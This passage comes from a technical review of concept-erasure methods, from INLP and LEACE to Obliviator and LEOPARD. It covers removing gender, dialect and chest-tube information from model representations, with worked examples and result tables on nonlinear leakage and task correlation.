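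The part-of-speech comparison comes from Belrose and colleagues, who sorted words into 18 types, such as nouns and verbs. Eighteen class means can differ from the overall mean in at most 17 independent directions, because their weighted deviations add up to zero. INLP removed 18 dimensions in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 360, almost half of BERT's 768. INLP harmed BERT's word predictions most when it edited layer 6, while LEACE did the most harm at layer 11. Because INLP removed so many dimensions, it is hard to say whether the damage at layer 6 had anything to do with parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also note that mean projection needs just one projection per class, whereas INLP needs a relatively high number.

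The third comparison comes from *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a language model's representation reveals that an answer is wrong. Before any edit, a classifier could tell correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94, depending on the model. The paper ran its erasure tests on the training part of the data, which can make an erasure look more complete than it would on new questions. This cannot explain why INLP did so much worse on the same data.

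INLP's extra rounds change the representation, but apparently not by removing more gender information. After 35 rounds on GloVe, agreement between the vectors and human judgments of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got almost the same rise, to 0.478 on average, with one mean projection followed by 34 random ones. Most of INLP's improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when almost no linear gender information remained.

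The results on the biographies are less clear-cut. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate mean difference for each of the 28 professions and projected out all 28. With word vectors, this left a slightly smaller TPR gap than 150 rounds of INLP (0.092 against 0.103). With BERT, it left a larger gap than 300 rounds of INLP (0.083 against 0.065). The additional INLP rounds may have removed something relevant that the mean differences miss, or they may have shrunk the gap only by degrading the representation.

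Gender can be removed in one step even if the network stores it in many places. Suppose that a representation has 100 numbers, each equal to +1 for women or −1 for men, plus independent noise. Every number predicts gender, so deleting ten would hardly matter. But subtracting the average of all 100 from each number removes gender entirely, and this subtraction projects out only one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). INLP would also finish in one round here, so finishing in one round doesn't show that a feature is confined to a few numbers.

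Ravfogel and colleagues observed that many mutually perpendicular directions each predict gender to some extent. This is almost unavoidable, because men and women have different averages along any direction that is not exactly perpendicular to the mean difference, and in 768 dimensions one can choose 768 mutually perpendicular directions of this sort. But the theorem shows that once the mean difference is removed, no linear trace of gender survives in the other directions.

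Successful erasure with one direction also doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses. As Cho and colleagues point out, it would succeed whether the mechanism had one dimension or eight. They therefore tried distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace such that swapping the part of the representation in that subspace between a correct and an incorrect answer flips a classifier's prediction. The best size was between one and five dimensions, depending on the model. The evidence for more than one is weak, because going from one dimension to the best number raised the AUC by at most 0.011. The test also measures what a classifier trained on the representations relies on, which may differ from what the language model relies on.

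### Outside the guarantee

The theorem covers one vector at one point in a network, so other layers, and the vectors for other words in the same text, may still carry the property. The edit also relies on means that the researcher computed before any further training of the encoder. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that further training can move the information into directions that a fixed projection does not remove. The paper's remedy is to refit the projection every five epochs.

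According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), linear guardedness holds on the sample used to estimate the class means but not automatically on unseen data, where the means will be slightly different.

The lack of a guarantee for subgroups, such as people in one profession, is a more serious gap. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that RLACE reduced linear prediction of gender from BERT to guessing, but the TPR gap fell only from 0.145 to 0.109 with a refitted readout. With a BERT model already trained to predict professions, the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Equal means guarantee that a linear readout's average score for "surgeon" is the same across all women as across all men, but the averages for female and male surgeons can still differ.

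Finally, the guarantee covers only linear predictors, and most networks apply nonlinear layers to their representations. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that after one RLACE projection had reduced linear classifiers' accuracy on the GloVe words to almost 50 percent, a neural network with a single hidden layer still predicted gender with more than 90 percent accuracy. Nonlinear erasure methods exist, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier ones as limited.

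## Traces that a linear method cannot see

A network with one hidden layer can still predict gender after a linear eraser has made the class means equal, because two groups with the same mean can differ in other ways. Suppose one number in a representation averages 0 for both men and women, but its standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women. Logistic regression learns nothing from this number and gives everyone the same score. Yet a value of 5 almost certainly belongs to a woman, since it lies five standard deviations from the men's average. The best rule switches from "man" to "woman" where the two bell curves cross:

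exp(−x²/2) = ½ exp(−x²/8)

This gives x² = (8/3) ln 2, so |x| is about 1.36. With equal numbers of men and women, a rule that classifies everyone with |x| above 1.36 as a woman and everyone else as a man is right for 83 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women, or 66 percent overall.

Gender can also depend on how two numbers combine. Suppose each number is +1 or −1 at random, and the signs match for women but differ for men (the exclusive-or pattern). Both groups average (0, 0), and neither number alone predicts gender, but their product is always +1 for women and −1 for men.

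LEACE would leave both datasets unchanged, because there is no covariance to remove. The linear guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, so a well-placed straight line would still beat guessing, with 58 percent accuracy in the first example and 75 percent in the second.

Nonlinear traces also explain why a small neural network could still recover gender from GloVe vectors after INLP. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) reports a similar test in which a nonlinear support vector machine reached 94 percent accuracy.

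### How a linear readout can leak

These traces are mostly harmless if only a linear readout with two classes follows the edit. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52 percent accuracy. A linear readout then labels everyone "surgeon" or "nurse". If it labeled 60 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men "surgeon", guessing "woman" for every "surgeon" and "man" for every "nurse" would be right 55 percent of the time. This is impossible because the readout is itself a linear classifier. The shares of women and men labeled "surgeon" can therefore differ by at most 4 points.

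*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proved bounds of this kind for two classes and showed that they fail for more than two. A readout with many classes gives each one a linear score and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step.

A four-class readout for the exclusive-or data could have the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The point (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the readout outputs class 1. In general, it outputs the class that matches the point's quadrant. Women are always in classes 1 and 3 and men in classes 2 and 4, so the class determines gender with certainty. Yet each class's score has the same average for both genders.

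Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this on BERT representations of the biographies after an RLACE projection. They trained a readout to choose whatever labels would best reveal gender, and with four to eight labels it recovered almost all the gender information. The labels were not professions, though, so the test shows how much a linear readout could leak but doesn't measure the leakage from a profession classifier.

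### Training against an adversary

An obvious remedy is to train the encoder against a nonlinear classifier. In this adversarial training, the classifier is trained to predict gender from the representation while the encoder learns the main task. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder is updated to make gender harder to predict.

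Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that adversarial training leaves gender and other attributes partly recoverable, and Ravfogel and colleagues cite this result as a reason for the turn to linear methods. In an extreme case of such recovery, reported in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, new classifiers reached 99 percent accuracy.

A classifier can fail to find information that is present because that information is hard to learn. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained an encoder to remove an unwanted attribute in one go. Neural-network probes did no better than chance on the encoder's output, but a support vector machine reached about 80 percent. When they compressed the representations to fewer dimensions, neural networks reached about 80 percent too. Compression cannot add information, so the first networks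 had failed only because the training was difficult.

### Erasure with kernels

Another approach makes the nonlinear problem linear by adding numbers computed from the original ones. In the example with unequal spreads, we can add x² alongside x. The average of x² is 1 for men and 4 for women, so the difference in spread becomes a difference in means, which a linear eraser can remove.

A kernel does this for very long lists without writing them out. It is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two representations and equals the inner product of their longer lists. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), corresponds to an infinitely long list. Kernelized Concept Erasure applies RLACE's two-player game to such lists.

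LEACE protects only against linear predictors, as the small example shows. Across both groups, x and x² are uncorrelated, and only x² covaries with gender. LEACE therefore replaces x² with its average, 2.5, for everyone and leaves x unchanged. No linear trace of gender remains in the pair (x, 2.5), but anyone can square x again and predict gender as well as before.

Akbari and colleagues point out that linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space. Iskander and colleagues add that kernelized erasure fails even against a classifier that uses the same kernel with different parameters. In their test on GloVe vectors, kernelized erasure did slightly worse than the linear methods.

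### Moving points to a curved boundary

Iskander and colleagues proposed iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which extends INLP to nonlinear classifiers. Each round trains a neural network to predict gender and then moves every representation towards the boundary where the network assigns both genders equal probability.

Following the usual cross-entropy gradient would be a poor way to do this. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct gender, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the factor is only 0.01, so the most clearly gendered representations hardly move. IGBP instead uses the loss ½[log(p/(1 − p))]², which is lowest at p = 0.5 and pushes hardest on those representations. With a suitable step size, the update is

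x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the network's log-odds for one gender. If f is linear, this is the INLP projection. If f is curved, it is one step of Newton's method for finding the boundary. In the unequal-spread example the ideal classifier has f(x) = 0.375x² − 0.69, and the update moves the point 3 to about 1.81, much closer to the boundary at 1.36.

| Method | Accuracy of a linear probe | Accuracy of a nonlinear probe |
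|---|---|---|
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

These results are for GloVe, where guessing would be right half the time. IGBP had trained against neural networks, whereas the nonlinear probe was a support vector machine, so IGBP's protection partly carried over to a different kind of classifier. But IGBP has the same weakness as INLP, because each round defends only against that round's classifier.

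### Making the distributions match

If the representations of men and women had the same distribution, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. Several methods are designed to match the two distributions directly.

FaRM and KRaM use rate-distortion theory, which measures how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision; the more spread out the vectors are, the more bits they take. Both methods train a network to spread out the representations within each gender, so that the two genders no longer form separate clusters. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that these networks are in principle invertible. Inverting the network would recover the gender information, so the erasure relies on making the network nearly impossible to invert in practice.

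Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the two distributions match. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a kernel k, this is

MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 × average k(woman, man)

where each average is over random pairs of people. MMD is the distance between the groups' averages in the kernel's feature space, and with a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the groups with standard deviations 1 and 2, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives 0.333 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094. The ordinary difference in means is zero.

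LEOPARD and kernelized erasure both use kernels, but kernelized erasure changes the long list and may leave x intact. LEOPARD changes the representation x itself and uses the kernel only to check the result, so no untouched copy of x remains to be squared again.

The choice of projection matters in the exclusive-or data. Keeping only the first number hides gender completely, but keeping the component along (1, 1) reveals it, because the men all land at 0 and the women at ±√2. In the unequal-spread example, no projection can make the spreads equal, so the only option is to delete the number.

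Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a version of LEACE first. On frozen BERT representations of the biographies, where chance is 53.5 percent, they found:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

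LEOPARD had to discard more than 700 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove the last traces of gender, and accuracy at predicting profession fell by 26 points. The loss was much smaller with tweets, where FaRM and KRaM reduced accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0 to 53.7 percent, while accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.8 to 73.9 percent. Dialect and sentiment were balanced in that dataset.

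### HSIC and Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues developed Obliviator, which measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance asks whether a linear function of the representation rises and falls with gender. HSIC considers smooth nonlinear functions as well. It finds the function of the representation and the function of gender that covary most, then the next such pair, and so on, and adds up the squares of their covariances. For n people, one can estimate it as

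HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

where K contains the kernel similarities between all pairs of representations, L contains the similarities between their gender labels, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and gender are independent.

For a binary property with labels 0 and 1, if L multiplies the labels and p is the share of women, then HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × MMD². In the unequal-spread example, HSIC is 0.094/16, or about 0.006. LEACE makes the ordinary covariance zero, and Obliviator is designed to do the same for HSIC, which is a broader measure.

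There is no formula for the solution, so Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. Train a small network to produce a new representation Z that has low HSIC with gender but high HSIC with the profession, the original representation, and the input to the current round. The loss is HSIC(Z, gender) minus a weighted sum of the other three.
2. Find functions of Z that have zero covariance with gender in the kernel's feature space and covary as much as possible with the things worth keeping. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The values of the best functions become the input to the next round.

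The method includes the second step because HSIC sums many dependencies into one number. Training in step 1 can lower the loss by discarding a weak but useful clue to the profession, and step 2 makes such clues more prominent before the next round. When Akbari and colleagues dropped the alternation and trained a single network, the accuracy of gender probes fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

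Akbari and colleagues tested each method with ten probes (seven support vector machines and three neural networks) and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to near chance for gender in the biographies and for dialect in two sets of tweets. The best earlier method left it 8 to 12 points above chance on frozen BERT representations, and 12 to 14 points above chance on versions fine-tuned for the main task. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test on the biographies, accuracy after KRaM was only 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues may have found more remaining information because they used a wider range of probes, although the implementations also differed.

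The last few percentage points of accuracy take the longest to remove. On frozen BERT, without using profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4 to 70 percent. Going from 60 percent to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total.

How much erasure reduces task accuracy depends on the model. The trade-off was similar for BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and better for a small Llama model. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, full erasure only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting professions, provided Obliviator could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender with profession and isn't necessarily inherent in the data. That can only be part of the explanation, since profession itself predicts gender when most nurses are women and most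 surgeons are men.

### What perfect erasure can preserve

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much information can survive perfect erasure. Let X be the original representation, A the property to erase and Z the result. Write I(Z; X) for the information that Z carries about X, in bits, and H for entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable. The eraser sees only X, so knowing A as well adds nothing:

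I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure means that the erased representation Z carries no information about the property A, so I(Z; A) = 0. The remaining information is I(Z; X | A), where X is the original representation. It cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X once A is known. If A is gender and X determines it, then H(X | A) = H(X) − H(A). With equal numbers of men and women, H(A) is one bit, so the bound allows all but one bit of the information in X to survive.

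This bound counts bits regardless of whether they are useful, which makes it less encouraging than it looks beside LEOPARD's loss of 26 points. For example, four equally common biographies, of a female surgeon, a female nurse, a male surgeon and a male nurse, carry two bits, and the bound allows one to survive. Giving the two surgeons one code and the two nurses another keeps one bit, hides gender and preserves the profession. Giving one code to the female surgeon and the male nurse, and the other to the female nurse and the male surgeon, also keeps one bit and hides gender, but the code then contains no information about the profession.

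The bad pairing is the exclusive-or pattern again. Another defect is that anyone who knows the person is a surgeon can determine the person's gender from the code. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses the same construction to show that a representation can be fully independent of a property and still reveal it to someone who knows the task label.

An eraser cannot always achieve even the bound in bits. *Fundamental Limits* achieves it when the groups' probabilities are the same up to reordering, as in this example. If the women are split evenly between two representations but the men are split 90 to 10, no one-to-one pairing works, and the eraser has to assign some codes at random. Finding the assignment that loses the least information for given output probabilities is NP-hard, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum. The theory also assumes a finite set of possible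 representations with known probabilities. For real embeddings, the paper estimates those probabilities from samples, which is difficult in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A finite sample cannot prove that erasure is complete. A sufficiently complicated function can separate almost any two sets of points, even if their gender labels were assigned at random. HSIC avoids this problem by favouring smooth functions, so an estimate near zero is only weak evidence against a very irregular dependence. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

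### Does the model use these traces?

The layers after the edit determine whether the model can use what a nonlinear probe detects. A linear readout with two classes can use very little of it. A single hidden layer is enough to use the difference in spread, because the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), add up to |x|. Many such layers follow an edit in the middle of a deep network, but with frozen weights they use the trace only if they already compute something like |x|.

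Ravfogel and colleagues compared how much gender information is used with how much is readable, on 15 random pairs of professions from the biographies. After an RLACE projection, they trained one readout to tell the professions apart and another to reveal as much about gender as possible. The profession readout's outputs revealed significantly less about gender than the other readout's. This fits the idea that models leave much of the readable information unused, but the comparison covers only the two-class case, where theory already limits the leak.

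For all 28 professions, one can compare how well a probe reads gender with the TPR gap. Iskander and colleagues measured both for frozen BERT and for RoBERTa, a later variant with a different training recipe:

| Method | BERT: probe accuracy | BERT: TPR gap | RoBERTa: probe accuracy | RoBERTa: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.3% | 0.156 | 97.3% | 0.193 |
| INLP | 95.8% | 0.135 | 81.3% | 0.107 |
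| RLACE | 98.6% | 0.135 | 90.9% | 0.118 |
| Kernelized erasure | 97.4% | 0.137 | 96.6% | 0.139 |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 0.099 | 65.7% | 0.095 |

With BERT, IGBP removed 37 percent of the gap and the linear methods removed 13 percent, which is some evidence that nonlinear traces affect the classifier's answers. With RoBERTa, however, RLACE removed 39 percent of the gap even though a probe could still predict gender with 91 percent accuracy. IGBP lowered the probe's accuracy much further but reduced the gap only modestly more. When Iskander and colleagues replaced a linear classifier inside IGBP with a network with one hidden layer, the gap shrank noticeably, but larger networks added little.

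Some of the gap remains even when probes detect almost nothing. Obliviator reduced the gap on the biographies from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek. Saillenfest and Lemberger's 50-dimensional version left a gap of 0.082, but the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.84 to 0.01, so a lingering stereotype is unlikely to explain most of the remaining gaps.

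Akbari and colleagues' results on tweets support the same conclusion. They used the setup that varies the share of happy tweets written in African American English, and ran Obliviator until probes could predict dialect with only 55 percent accuracy.

| Ratio | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.091 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.241 | 0.105 | 75.6% | 69.6% |
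| 0.7 | 0.321 | 0.092 | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.382 | 0.092 | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The gap ends at about 0.09 to 0.10 however strong the spurious correlation is, even at a ratio of 0.5, where there is no correlation. If the gap cannot fall below 0.09 at any ratio, Obliviator removed nearly all of the spurious effect at 0.8. However, the loss of accuracy may explain part of the fall in the gap, as with INLP.

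These experiments with LEOPARD and Obliviator trained a new nonlinear classifier on the edited representations, so the gaps show what such a classifier can learn to use. Finding out what the original network used would require freezing its later layers and checking whether a nonlinear edit changes its answers more than a linear edit that does equal damage to the rest of the representation.

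## When the feature is correlated with the task

Erasing dialect from tweets hardly affected Akbari and colleagues' sentiment classifier when dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, but lowered its accuracy by almost 15 points when the correlation was strongest. Correlation makes a feature harder to remove cleanly because the directions that encode it overlap with those that encode the task. An eraser may then remove information the task needs, leave the feature detectable among examples with the same label, or both.

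### Why a gender probe also uses profession

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a probe to find the feature. If profession helps to predict gender, a gender probe will use profession. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe may use profession even when profession cannot improve its accuracy, because gender information alone already gives 100 percent.

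Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if a straight line can separate the groups and training continues long enough.) Suppose the first number in a representation carries only profession and the second only gender, and there are four people:

| Person | Representation | Distance from a boundary that uses gender only | Distance from the best boundary |
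|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.12 |
| Male surgeon | (−0.5, −1) | 1 | 1.12 |
| Female surgeon | (−0.5, 2) | 2 | 1.57 |
| Male nurse | (0.5, −2) | 2 | 1.57 |

A probe that looks only at the second number classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. The two people nearest its boundary are the female nurse and the male surgeon, and for this pair profession predicts gender too. If the probe tilts by a small angle θ towards profession, their distance becomes

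cos θ + 0.5 sin θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + θ/2

For small angles, the gain of θ/2 is larger than the loss of θ²/2, so the margin grows. The female surgeon and the male nurse move closer to the boundary, but they started farther from it than the margin. The best probe points along (1, 2) and has a margin of √1.25, or about 1.12.

In general, the probe uses task information whenever that information can separate the feature's two groups among the examples nearest the clean boundary. A correlation between the feature and the task among a few of these examples is therefore enough for the probe to use task information.

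INLP now removes the direction (1, 2). The female nurse and the male surgeon both land on (0, 0), so their professions can no longer be told apart. The female surgeon moves to (−1.2, 0.6) and the male nurse to (1.2, −0.6). The first number used to depend on profession alone, but now it also depends on gender. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. A profession readout that used only the first number, and so ignored gender, would now give different outputs for male and female nurses. Later projections cannot undo the mixing. Each one shrinks the representation further, and enough of them can destroy all the task information, as the second round does in this example.

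Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Suppose an encoder compresses the two numbers into one, and a classifier is trained to predict profession from that number while an adversary is trained to predict gender from it. Ideally, the encoder would pass on only profession. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, another encoder passes on some gender information too, yet leaves the adversary exactly as accurate and gives the profession classifier a larger margin. Under a further assumption about the borderline examples, this second encoder also has a lower combined training loss.

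### Clean classifiers that removal made worse

These proofs assume a frozen representation that keeps the task and the feature in separate numbers. The experiments drop that assumption and use ordinary training on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Feature to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words, such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
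| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the feature. They trained these classifiers only on examples with the same value of the feature, such as sentences without negation words. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then fitted INLP to data in which the feature matched the label in a fraction κ of the examples, where κ = 0.5 means no correlation, and kept the readout frozen.

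On MultiNLI, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation, but not when there was no correlation (κ = 0.5). This suggests that the correlation caused the drop, not just the number of projections. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. The results on the synthetic texts are less clear, because accuracy fell to 50 percent even without correlation, though more slowly.

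Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but it can leave the classifier more dependent on the feature than it was before INLP. The synthetic texts make it possible to test this directly by changing a text's length and measuring how the prediction changes. At κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, which was more than at the start.

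Here accuracy dropped even though the classifiers had not used the feature. This is also a problem for amnesic probing, which removes a property with INLP and treats a drop in task accuracy as evidence that the model was using it.

Kumar and colleagues evaluated adversarial training with a spuriousness score, based on accuracy on examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. If a clean classifier gets 80 percent of these right and the tested one gets 60 percent, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets, and it raised the score from zero on the synthetic texts. It also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start relying on negation words.

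The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off near κ instead of 50 percent. This would be expected even after perfect removal, because a classifier that knows whether two sentences contradict each other can use that to correctly guess whether there is a negation word in a fraction κ of cases. Probe accuracy near κ therefore cannot show whether the feature is still there.

### Equal overall, unequal within each profession

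LEACE and mean projection use class averages instead of a trained probe, but correlation affects the averages too. Suppose that being a nurse rather than a surgeon adds 1 to the first number of a representation, and being a woman rather than a man adds 1 to the second. If 80 percent of the women but only 20 percent of the men are nurses, women average 0.6 more on the first number because more of them are nurses. The difference between the averages for women and men is then (0.6, 1), although the difference between a woman and a man in the same profession is (0, 1).

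Projecting out (0.6, 1) leaves a single coordinate, (x₁ − 0.6x₂)/√1.36:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Male nurses | (1, 0) | 0.86 |
| Female surgeons | (0, 1) | −0.51 |
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | 0.34 |

Men and women now both average 0.17, so the representation linearly guards gender. Within each profession, however, women are 0.51 below men. Before the edit, women as a whole looked more like nurses than men did, but now a woman looks less like a nurse than a man in the same job.

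We can see what this does to the TPR gap by adding random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the original numbers. A least-squares classifier trained before the edit recognises 90 percent of the female nurses and 72 percent of the male ones. One trained after the edit recognises 63 percent of the women and 91 percent of the men. The gap goes from 18 points in favour of women to 28 points against them. The root mean square ignores the sign, so it would show only that the gap grew.

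The TPR gap compares men and women with the same label, whereas whole-population erasure makes men and women equal across all labels together, so such erasure is not guaranteed to close the gap. This helps explain why RLACE reduced a linear gender probe to chance accuracy but left three quarters of the gap on the biographies.

That is why Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP within a single profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues went further, using 28 projections, one for each profession, to make the averages for men and women equal in every profession, at least on the data used for fitting. With BERT, a gap of 0.083 still remained, so linear differences within professions cannot account for all of the remaining effect. Even when men and women have equal average scores, different shares of them can get the right label.

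### Why no eraser can do both

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if profession and gender are correlated, no projection can make men and women equal both overall and within each profession while keeping a linear signal about profession in the representation.

The argument needs only averages. Take any linear score that is d higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender, and let m be the average score of surgeons, with a subscript for gender. The overall averages are

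women: m_w + 0.8d
men: m_m + 0.2d

If these are equal, then m_w − m_m = −0.6d. In the example d is 0.86, which gives the −0.51 in the table. In general the difference is −βd, where β is the difference in the label's rate between the two groups. It is zero only if β is zero (no correlation) or d is zero (the score carries no information about profession). If d differs between men and women, the averages can match in one profession, but not in the other.

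The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. If the edited representation is completely independent of gender but still contains information about profession, it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession. Obliviator and LEOPARD cannot avoid this conflict because they aim for complete independence.

LEACE can also leave some of the gender difference in place when gender and profession are uncorrelated. It removes one direction, but female nurses may differ from male nurses in one direction while female surgeons differ from male surgeons in another. Some difference then survives in at least one profession, even if β is zero.

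*Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this conditional leakage, meaning information about the feature among examples with the same task label, from what it calls imputation, which is guessing the feature from the task label alone. In the example, someone who knows that a person is a nurse can guess "woman" and be right 80 percent of the time without access to the representation.

### Faces and chest X-rays

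To measure conditional leakage, the paper applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. In each of 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, one attribute was the task and the other was the feature. The magnitude of β ranged from 0 to 0.684.

After LEACE, a classifier given the task label could still detect the feature among images with the same label. Its AUC averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model (0.5 is chance). LEACE left 91 to 97 percent of the original conditional leakage, measured as AUC minus 0.5.

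But most of this leakage has little to do with correlation. The best classifiers were usually neural networks, which can use the nonlinear traces that LEACE doesn't remove. With representations from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear classifier given the label reached only 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. This increase is consistent with the theorem but small compared with the leakage the neural networks detected.

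In the medical study, the feature is much more strongly correlated with the task. The study uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the feature is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A pneumothorax is visible in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so β is 0.77. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers use the tube as a shortcut.

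| AUC | No removal | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of linear classifier and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

In RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, LEACE made a linear classifier much worse at detecting pneumothorax, and the pattern of its errors matches the worked example. A chest tube counted as evidence for pneumothorax before the edit and against it afterward. When the classifier separated pneumothorax cases from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube, its AUC was 0.063 higher for treated cases than for untreated ones before LEACE, and 0.194 lower after.

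Some of the remaining linear leakage comes from estimating the averages on one sample and applying the edit to another. When *Erasing the Wrong Thing* fitted LEACE on the same images that it released, a linear classifier reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. The task-conditional version lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage that the theorem makes unavoidable was present but modest, even with a correlation this strong.

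### Erasing within each label

Task-conditional LEACE, in the last column of the table, computes the covariance between the representation and the feature separately for each task label. It then removes both resulting directions in whitened space, as LEACE does with its single direction. This is one fixed linear edit, so it can be applied to new examples without labels.

In the nurse example, women differ from men by (0, 1) in both professions, so the method deletes the second number and keeps the first. A least-squares classifier then recognises 84 percent of both female and male nurses, so the gap is zero. Women still average 0.6 more than men overall, because more of them are nurses.

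That overall difference is the first drawback, because it makes the method unsuitable for hiding gender from people who don't know the profession. On the X-rays, a classifier that wasn't given the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUC of 0.857 after task-conditional erasure and 0.804 after ordinary LEACE. By this kind of test, task-conditional erasure leaks more, even though the two methods leak about the same amount within each diagnosis.

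The method also needs examples labeled for both the task and the feature, with enough in every combination. Images with a tube but no pneumothorax are rare, so the method estimated one of its two directions from only about 100 of them. Among images without pneumothorax, a linear classifier detected the tube slightly more easily than after ordinary LEACE. With 28 professions, the method could require up to 28 directions.

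The advantage of task-conditional LEACE also depends on how strongly the feature is correlated with the task. For the most strongly correlated third of the face pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the task loss from comparing images with different values of the feature. For the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Like LEACE, task-conditional LEACE does not protect against neural networks.

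### Keeping the covariance with the task

Another approach accepts whole-population erasure but tries to limit the damage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection called SPLINCE. If c is the covariance of the representation with the feature and t its covariance with the task, SPLINCE is the smallest linear edit P for which

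Pc = 0 and Pt = t

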